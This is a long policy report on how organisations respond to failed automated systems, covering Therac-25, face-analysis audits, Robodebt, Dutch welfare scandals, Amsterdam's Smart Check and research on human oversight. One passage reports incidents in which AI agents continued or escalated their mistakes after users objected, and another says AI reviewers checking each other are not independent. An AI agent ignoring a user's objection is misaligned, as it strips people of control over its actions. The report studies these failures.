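Unlike these companies, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) gave a precise figure for the effectiveness of its repair in 1985, and the figure was badly wrong. AECL made the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that relied on software for safety functions that earlier models had performed with hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal.

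After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that sensed the position of a turntable inside the machine, so they changed how the machine detected that position. AECL then said the new design was safer than the old one by at least "five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times). Four of the six known accidents happened within the next year and a half.

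Investigators later found that at least some of the overdoses came from software errors unrelated to the switch. In Tyler, Texas, the machine could deliver the wrong beam if an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. AECL's calculation might have been right about the switch, but it was no guide to the machine's safety, because nobody had established that the switch had caused the overdoses. In 1987, US and Canadian regulators had the machines taken out of routine use until AECL made more extensive changes, including hardware safeguards that did not depend on the software.

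### A repair that outsiders confirmed

Face analysis software is a better example. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men's faces from women's. The photos showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs did well on lighter-skinned men and much worse on darker-skinned women.

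The companies released new versions. In August 2018, more than a year after the first test, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested those versions on the same photos and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Program | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

This is strong evidence of improvement, because outside researchers ran both tests, using the same photos and method. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined, and found that they misclassified 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The comparison suggests that public criticism had some effect on the companies it named and that industry-wide progress doesn't fully explain the improvements, though five companies are too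 few to prove this.

The second test also provided a check on the companies' claims. Microsoft had announced that it had cut errors for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. On the researchers' photos, its errors for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14, which is close enough to support the claim. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, using photos it had collected itself. The researchers measured 17 percent, which was a large improvement but still almost five times the rate IBM had reported. Differences in the photos and in the program's settings may explain part of the gap.

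The companies knew about the first study, so they could have adjusted their programs to suit photos like the ones it used. A new set of faces would have been a harder test. The result also covers only one task, and a program that sorts faces by sex more accurately may still be a bad tool for the police or an employer. Even so, anyone who cited the 2017 error rates against Microsoft's program in late 2018 would have been relying on a failure the company had largely repaired.

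It helped that the failure was easy to define and repeat. Engineers could see which group the programs misclassified, collect more suitable training photos and run the test again. Outsiders could also reproduce the original failure, which makes a repair easier to trust. The failures at Waymo and xAI were harder to reproduce, because Waymo's taxis had to deal with changing traffic and a remote assistant, and xAI had to anticipate whatever people on X might ask for.

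### Which repairs are common?

These five cases do not show what organisations usually do after a failure. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* examined 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents, using one news article for each. A language model extracted the responses described in each article and sorted them into 32 types. The model found no response in 2,803 entries, and the researchers could classify 6,893 of the rest.

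| Response | Share of classified entries, by collection |
|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system, or limiting its use | 20–25% |
| Training staff or supporting the people affected | 11–17% |
| Compensation or commercial restrictions | 13–16% |

Investigation was the most common of the 32 types in all three collections. An investigation may lead to a repair, but it doesn't change the system by itself. If a supplier says it fully investigated an old failure, a council still has to ask what the supplier changed as a result.

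The figures probably understate technical repairs. Companies rarely publish details of how they retrained a model or changed their monitoring, whereas lawsuits and fines are public and make good news stories. The study also counts promises along with completed actions. It does not measure whether any response worked, so it cannot show that restricting a system is more effective than retraining it.

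A failed system can return to use before its repair is complete. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and resumed the service that spring, while the authority was still investigating. The news site CNET issued corrections to more than half of its AI-written articles, although it had assured readers that a human editor checked them before publication. It told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

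### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

In most of the five cases in the first table, the system failed again after its repair. This doesn't show that most repairs fail, because a repair that works usually goes unreported. Therac-25 became famous because the overdoses continued, and journalists returned to Waymo and Grok because there was something new to report. The face analysis study is well known partly because two researchers repeated their test, and Project Vend because Anthropic chose to write about it.

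Suppose companies repair 100 AI systems and 80 of the repairs work. If the press reports 5 percent of the successes and 60 percent of the failures, the public will hear about 4 successes and 12 failures. Someone who collected these stories would conclude that three in four repairs fail, when the true figure is one in five.

Companies can make repairs look more successful than they are by publishing their successes and not reporting the repairs that didn't work. To estimate a real success rate, a regulator would have to list repairs when companies announce them, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and then check every system on the list a year later.

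## Did governments carry lessons from one failed welfare algorithm to the next?

A repair can show what an organisation learned from its own failure, but not whether anyone else learned from it. Welfare agencies are a good place to look for that wider learning because Australia and the Netherlands both had national scandals over automated benefit checks, held public inquiries, and had other systems with similar faults. Amsterdam also designed a new system with the Dutch scandals in mind.

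| System | What the software did | Type of software |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Estimated past income and raised debts | Fixed formula |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | Cancelled payments after an official recorded a failure | Fixed rule |
| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | Scored parents' risk of fraud | Machine learning |
| Student grant checks, Netherlands | Picked students for home visits | Risk profile written by staff |
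| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Scored welfare applications | Machine learning |

Robodebt affected more people than any other system in the table, but a council that searched only for AI failures might leave it out. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who notes that the scheme "was not technically an AI system".

### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on how much a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had declared with the annual figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had named, often a whole year. A Royal Commission investigated the scheme, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

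Suppose, to simplify, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. She then finds a job paying A$1,300 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports A$16,900 for the year, which averages A$650 over 26 fortnights. The software would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$250 for each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and she would get a bill for A$3,250 although she owed nothing.

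Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department had said on its website that people needed to keep payslips for only six months. At the scheme's height, the department sent 20,000 letters a week and deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off them so that people would respond online.

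In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact, which gave it reason to expect that the software would apply averaging to most of the people it processed. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the online system went into full use in September 2016. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those the online system had covered.

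The government also received many legal warnings. In late 2014, its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a February 2015 briefing for ministers said that the law would have to change. But the proposal prepared for Cabinet a few weeks later said that no legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. Tribunal members later set aside individual debts because an average could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible, but officials did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

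The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt in 2017 but decided not to question its legality in his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

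### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Many Australian job seekers have to attend appointments and apply for jobs in return for income support. Since 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has recorded when they fail to do so and applied penalties. Until April 2022, the law said that an official who found a persistent failure with no reasonable excuse "must" reduce or cancel the person's payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

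*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) reports that nobody changed the software when the law began requiring officials to make an extra decision before cancelling a payment. The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure with no reasonable excuse, so officials took part in the process but had no chance to decide against cancelling. This happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the government had ordered a pause.

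The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had intended the new wording to reflect existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the amendment meant. Services Australia, the agency that ran the payments, asked about the removal of "must" but accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change. Quality checks were unlikely to catch the error, because both agencies assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

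Officials had also promised that Robodebt would not change how they assessed income. The Royal Commission found that nobody closely involved could have believed that promise, whereas the Ombudsman attributed DEWR's error mainly to mistaken assumptions and poor consultation. Punishing dishonest officials might deter another Robodebt, but it would not have prevented DEWR's error.

Slow legal advice was a problem in both cases. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Department of Social Services finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not. Two months later, outside lawyers alerted DEWR to the problem with the cancellations. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024, paused the cancellations in July and got the final advice in September, six months after the draft and twice as long as the commission had recommended for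 the other department.

DEWR cited the response to Robodebt as its reason for delaying a safeguard. The 2022 law required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy. DEWR drafted one, but after the Royal Commission it delayed issuing the framework so that the document would be consistent with planned rules for the whole government. It had still not issued the framework in August 2025, more than three years after Parliament required one. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later.

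When the government responded to the Royal Commission in November 2023, social services minister Amanda Rishworth promised reforms so that a failure like Robodebt "can never happen again", according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The unlawful cancellations were continuing at the time, and DEWR had known about the possible problem for two months.

Welfare advocates called the cancellations "Robodebt 2.0" (Green Left, *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’*, 2025). DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations (*Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* said that during 2026 the department would remove automated decisions where the law required this. Officials would also consider circumstances such as a risk of homelessness before cutting anyone's payment. These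 plans are sensible, but they are weak evidence of improvement until someone checks a sample of the new decisions.

The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. The cancellations affected far fewer people, although losing a payment that is already below the poverty line can be catastrophic. The government also reacted faster. Robodebt continued for 15 months after the law firm's draft advice, while the cancellations continued for about four. DEWR's secretary reported the error to the Ombudsman, who this time ruled on its legality. Officials had apparently become somewhat better at responding to errors, but not at checking that their software followed the law. The problem may also go beyond these cancellations, since the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system in June 2025 and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound.

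### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and student grants

The Dutch government used a risk model to help find fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article first published in MIT Technology Review. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

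The model helped decide whom officials suspected, but much of the harm came from how officials then treated those people. The Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), found that the authorities treated small mistakes as fraud, that repayments could be very high, and that the administrative courts ignored the devastating results. Money recovered from claimants also gave agencies a reason to look for fraud where there was none. In the House's *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, the committee's chair described letters demanding €125,000 within a short time. A less biased model might have spread such letters more evenly, but it would not have reduced the sums demanded.

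The committee warned that "it could happen again tomorrow" because the patterns that had caused the scandal were still in place, but it did not estimate how likely this was. The Dutch government replied in December 2024 that it wanted to break those patterns.

Days after the inquiry reported, a case involving student grants supported its warning. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and the education agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose whose address to check. The profile was based on a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. In March 2024, the accounting firm PwC found that the checks had fallen disproportionately on students with a migration background, although the profile did not include their origins. The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and the government later decided to repay about €61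 million to more than 10,000 students. DUO kept using the profile until 2023, two years after the government resigned over childcare benefits.

DUO's profile and Robodebt's formula did serious harm without machine learning. It is more useful to distinguish software that calculates what someone owes from software that chooses whom to check. Someone with the right payslips could show that a Robodebt bill was wrong. But a student could not tell from one home visit that DUO was checking some groups more than others, because that takes records of many students. Machine learning adds to the difficulty, since a model can develop biases that nobody chose and that change when it processes new cases.

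### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to Amsterdam, said the city had learned from earlier failures. One was in Rotterdam, where a model ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

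Amsterdam ran many such tests. Its model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each piece of information affects the score. In *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, the city said one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the application. It also planned to train staff not to rely too heavily on the model, and it assessed the effects on privacy and human rights.

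The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The committee objected to the use of age, among other things, and the designers removed it. In March 2022 the committee also advised the city to stop the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city rejected this advice.

Before the live pilot, the city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in several ways.

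| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By most of these measures, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

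The designers then reweighted the training data, for example by giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But it widened the difference in how often a flag was wrong, and it made the model less fair to full-time parents. Lighthouse Reports notes that such trade-offs are unavoidable when groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation.

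In a 2023 pilot, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model had performed about 20 percent better than caseworkers in internal tests, but this advantage almost disappeared in the pilot, and it was now biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city had earlier found the same two biases in its caseworkers, and it is unclear whether the model was worse than they were. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which ruled out a direct comparison, while the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications.

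Chance could also explain some of the bias in such a small pilot. Suppose the model screened 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, the same 22 percent relative difference as in the pilot. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8 percent of the time. The city's evaluation found the analysis of bias inconclusive, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

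Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte.

### Did Amsterdam learn too much from earlier failures?

Some people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have added several thousand applications and made it much easier to tell real bias from chance. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process that was also biased. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

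If they are right, Amsterdam took the lesson of the earlier scandals too far by treating bias as unacceptable in an algorithm while tolerating it in staff. Groot Wassink's explanation to the council gives this view some support. He said that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Caseworkers would also have failed if the city had required certainty that they did not discriminate.

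But a pilot is meant to find such problems before a system affects many more people. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find a higher proportion of real errors, while treating groups fairly. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model did not achieve this. If a model finds errors no better than caseworkers do, the city has little reason to accept any new risk, even if the model is no more biased.

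Which view is right therefore depends largely on whether the model worked better than the caseworkers. The city found in its evaluation that the model appeared to work better and that it wrongly flagged fewer people. If the model did work better, Amsterdam gave up a real benefit, and the argument that it over-applied the precedent is much stronger. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, which makes its less favourable account easier to check. On that evidence, it was reasonable to stop using the model in its existing form.

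The city had less clear grounds for ruling out later versions. A higher flagging threshold, for example, might have prevented many of the needless investigations. But Bodaar later said that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants, which goes further than the results of one pilot can justify. Some critics had objections that better results in another pilot would not answer. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether a government should ever use past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do.

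### Which lessons travelled?

Bias testing spread widely in the Netherlands. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) lists a 2021 handbook written for the interior ministry, Amsterdam's own 2022 handbook and a national framework that has collected practical guidance since 2024. A technical agreement on testing methods is in development. But lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how closely statistical tests match the legal test for discrimination. Amsterdam could show that its corrected model treated two groups equally on one measure, but this did not settle whether the model was lawful.

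Amsterdam was also unusually open and gave journalists several versions of its model. In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and make their rules available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, and the government agreed. In April 2026, MP Kate Chaney wrote that nothing had changed, although the government was introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability support (Chaney, 2026, *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*).

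The burden of proof has changed much less. Robodebt recipients had to disprove debts calculated from their average income, and the Dutch inquiry found that the law made individuals responsible for managing the risks of complex rules. Under the Australian law as amended in 2022, job seekers must still satisfy the government that they had a reasonable excuse. The amendment allowed officials to be lenient, but the software then prevented this.

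Governments have also been slow to adopt better appeals processes. During Robodebt, the tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, which made it easier for the department to ignore its rulings on averaging. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important decisions, and the Dutch inquiry recommended easier access to legal aid. Smart Check's safeguards were mostly checks by city staff, and its register entry describes no way for applicants to contest a flag.

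Bias testing probably spread more easily than reforms to the burden of proof or appeals because a project team can do it with its own data and staff. Those reforms may require governments to change the law, pay for more legal help and accept that they will recover less money. A council could therefore test its screening model thoroughly for bias and still repeat one of Robodebt's worst features by expecting claimants to disprove each flag with payslips they no longer have.

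## Does added human oversight do what is claimed for it?

Amsterdam relied on staff to check Smart Check's flags, and the council in the benefits example has added a review panel. Both cases involve a common claim that people will now catch mistakes like those the old system made. Whether they will depends on what their job is, and "human oversight" can mean several different jobs.

### Five forms of oversight

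Policy documents often describe a person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "over the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results. Dividing these jobs a little further helps when comparing oversight with a particular past failure.

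| Form of oversight | What must be true for it to catch the earlier failure |
|---|---|
| A person approves each decision | The error shows in what the person sees, and they have the time, skill and authority to reject it |
| A person handles hard cases | Something identifies the cases the system gets wrong and sends them to that person |
| Auditors check decisions later | The records reveal the error, the sample includes it, and someone can still repair the harm |
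| An independent board reviews the system | The board receives the evidence, and someone has to act on its findings |
| Someone can halt the system | They learn of the failure in time, are willing to act, and the system really stops |

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several cases where these conditions were not met. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, staff assigned to review Robodebt's notices had targets that rewarded the number of notices issued, and many staff approved notices without checking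 them properly.

Sending only hard cases to a person saves time, but a model that confidently misreads a payslip may not send it to anyone. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Reviewers can also misjudge the hard cases they receive, as Waymo's remote assistant did with the school bus.

Auditors can find problems that no single case reveals, such as the pattern in the Dutch checks on student grants. But they find them after the harm is done, and they can easily miss a rare error. If five of 1,000 decisions contain the same error and auditors check a random 10 percent, they have a 59 percent chance of missing all five.

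An oversight board with all the expertise it needs can still have no effect. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

The power to halt a system can also fail for technical reasons. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents involving AI agents, including some where a person noticed a problem but could not regain control. In 25 of 42 such failures with less autonomous agents, the agent continued or escalated its mistake after the user objected. The collection contains only incidents, so it cannot show how often objections work. But these failures are a reason why a stop command should cut off the agent's access from outside rather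 than rely on the agent to obey.

### Do reviewers notice errors and bias?

Researchers had doubts about human review well before the current generation of AI. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

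Green found weaknesses in all three approaches. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them without checking them. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and the evidence suggested that they usually did not. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made a different mistake with risk scores, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. Walter (2023) cites a later study that found that following the recommendations would have put considerably fewer people in jail without making the public less safe. None of the seven policies defined "meaningful" involvement.

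Green also worried that a promise of human review makes a faulty system easier to approve and lets agencies blame junior staff when it fails. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before using the algorithm. That is a good standard for claims of improvement. But the review covered only people who judge individual decisions, so it is not evidence against audits or independent boards.

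The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third had advice from an AI that used applicants' gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

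Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But the advice still affected their choices. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. People can therefore reject a lot of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias.

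The participants earned money when the applicants they chose performed well, but nothing for being fair. So the experiment shows what professionals do when fairness isn't part of their job, which is probably a common situation. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. Summarising the study, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

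People can also miss plain factual errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 US residents to different versions of a task in which they checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any figure they rejected. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, and sceptics caught errors more reliably. A city encourages caseworkers to confirm flags if they can confirm one with a click but must write a justification to overturn it.

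*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people catch obvious and hidden errors in AI-written code. The 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote correct code, code that visibly failed a check, or code with a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not expose the problem. A false benefits flag is more like a hidden defect, since it looks the same as a correct one.

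One of the largest measured effects comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
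|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this gap could come from good suggestions helping people, not only from bad ones misleading them. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence.

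### When human review helps

Automation bias seems to be weaker when experts do their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four that did not find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The mammogram experiment shows that experts can still have the bias, but a city shouldn't assume that its trained caseworkers will behave like online workers.

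Green mentions one encouraging case from government. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of possible child neglect and abuse, and staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The county had given supervisors full discretion over these decisions.

A medical trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) also had good results. It used the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from an AI called AMIE and one without. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1 percent of those made with it and 24.3 percent of those made without it. The doctors could look at the original scans and test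 results, and could question AMIE about its answers. In one case AMIE described an abnormality that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew it when the doctor asked about it.

The AMIE trial is good evidence that doctors can work well with an AI, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. It compared doctors who used AMIE with doctors who did not, so AMIE's good advice may explain most of the gain. The doctors reported invented details in about 8 percent of cases, but that figure excludes any they missed.

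The successful cases suggest that reviewers need information the AI has not filtered, which the cardiologists had with AMIE, and authority to disagree, which Allegheny's supervisors had. They also need time, as the Polish advisers' workloads show. There is less evidence that feedback helps. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they needed to learn whether their decisions had been right and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, but the study did not test whether either would have helped.

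Explanations of the AI's reasoning have had mixed results. Walter cites an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias. The EDPS cites another, with 220 clinicians, in which wrong treatment recommendations made the clinicians less accurate when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. The difference may be whether the explanation exposes a flaw or makes a wrong answer sound reasonable.

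Reviewers also need to understand their job. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI grader started by regrading every test. Some groups then suggested concentrating on tests the AI was likely to misjudge, such as those with unusual answers. A panel with limited time could likewise concentrate on the kinds of claim that caused trouble in the earlier case.

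All this evidence shares a weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. These experiments can show that a claimed safeguard might fail, but a city needs data from its own panel to know how often it fails.

### When the reviewer shares the system's weakness

A reviewer is unlikely to catch an error if whatever caused it also misleads the reviewer. Suppose, as before, that 12 of the 20 errors in the council's pilot came from misread payslips and eight from outdated wage records. A panel that looks at the payslips could catch all 12. If it checks the other eight against the same outdated records, it will confirm all eight, however careful its members are.

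The shared cause can be an assumption, such as the belief at both Australian agencies that the automatic cancellations were lawful. It can also be the AI's advice, since two caseworkers who each see a high risk score are not really giving independent opinions. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers may overstate the quality of their work if they all saw the same AI suggestion first.

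Review by a second AI can have the same weakness. *Beyond accuracy* tested several configurations from one family of models and cautions that their agreement is not independent evidence. Project Vend's supervising agent may have shown this weakness in practice.

The council can reduce these shared causes by giving the panel a different source of information, such as current pay figures from employers. It can also have reviewers record their own judgment on a sample of claims before they see the model's score. If they agree with the model much more often when they see the score first, the score is influencing them.

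### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Reviewers may also have a reason not to report what they find. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) gives a cautionary example from cloud computing. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, relies partly on outside firms to assess those services. The firms are meant to be independent, but they are hired and paid by the companies they assess.

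An earlier investigation by ProPublica, where Dudley works, examined FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos still officially recommended the service. It stands by that recommendation and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it cooperated with its auditors, and the agency that houses FedRAMP says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

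The claim about what the firms said in private depends on one unnamed reviewer. But ProPublica also reports that FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on, in confidence, criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports, which suggests that FedRAMP did not fully trust those reports. A council that buys a system based on such a report has no private channel, so it sees only what the assessor was willing to write down.

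Payment does not fully explain the failure. FedRAMP's own reviewers, whom Microsoft did not pay, also found serious problems and said they lacked confidence in assessing the service's security. FedRAMP still authorised it in December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because agencies were already using it. An independent board that first reports on a system after it is in wide use could face the same pressure to approve it.

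FedRAMP now also certifies AI companies. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity was the first company to complete a faster version of the process at roughly the old "moderate" level. A city that wants an outside assessment of its own system could choose the assessor itself, charge the supplier a fixed fee, and require the full report before signing a contract.

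### Signs that oversight is working

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends recording how often reviewers override a system. If the council's panel has reviewed 1,000 flags and never overturned one, it may be approving them automatically, or the model may be very accurate. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the panel may have caught errors or dismissed correct flags. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study often rejected the AI's advice and still reproduced its bias. To interpret the override rate, someone has to recheck a sample of both confirmed and overturned flags without knowing what the panel decided.

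Even the panel's overall accuracy can mislead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations made people more likely to say yes but did not change their performance. A panel affected this way might miss fewer overpayments but confirm more wrongful investigations, with no change in its accuracy. The council should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

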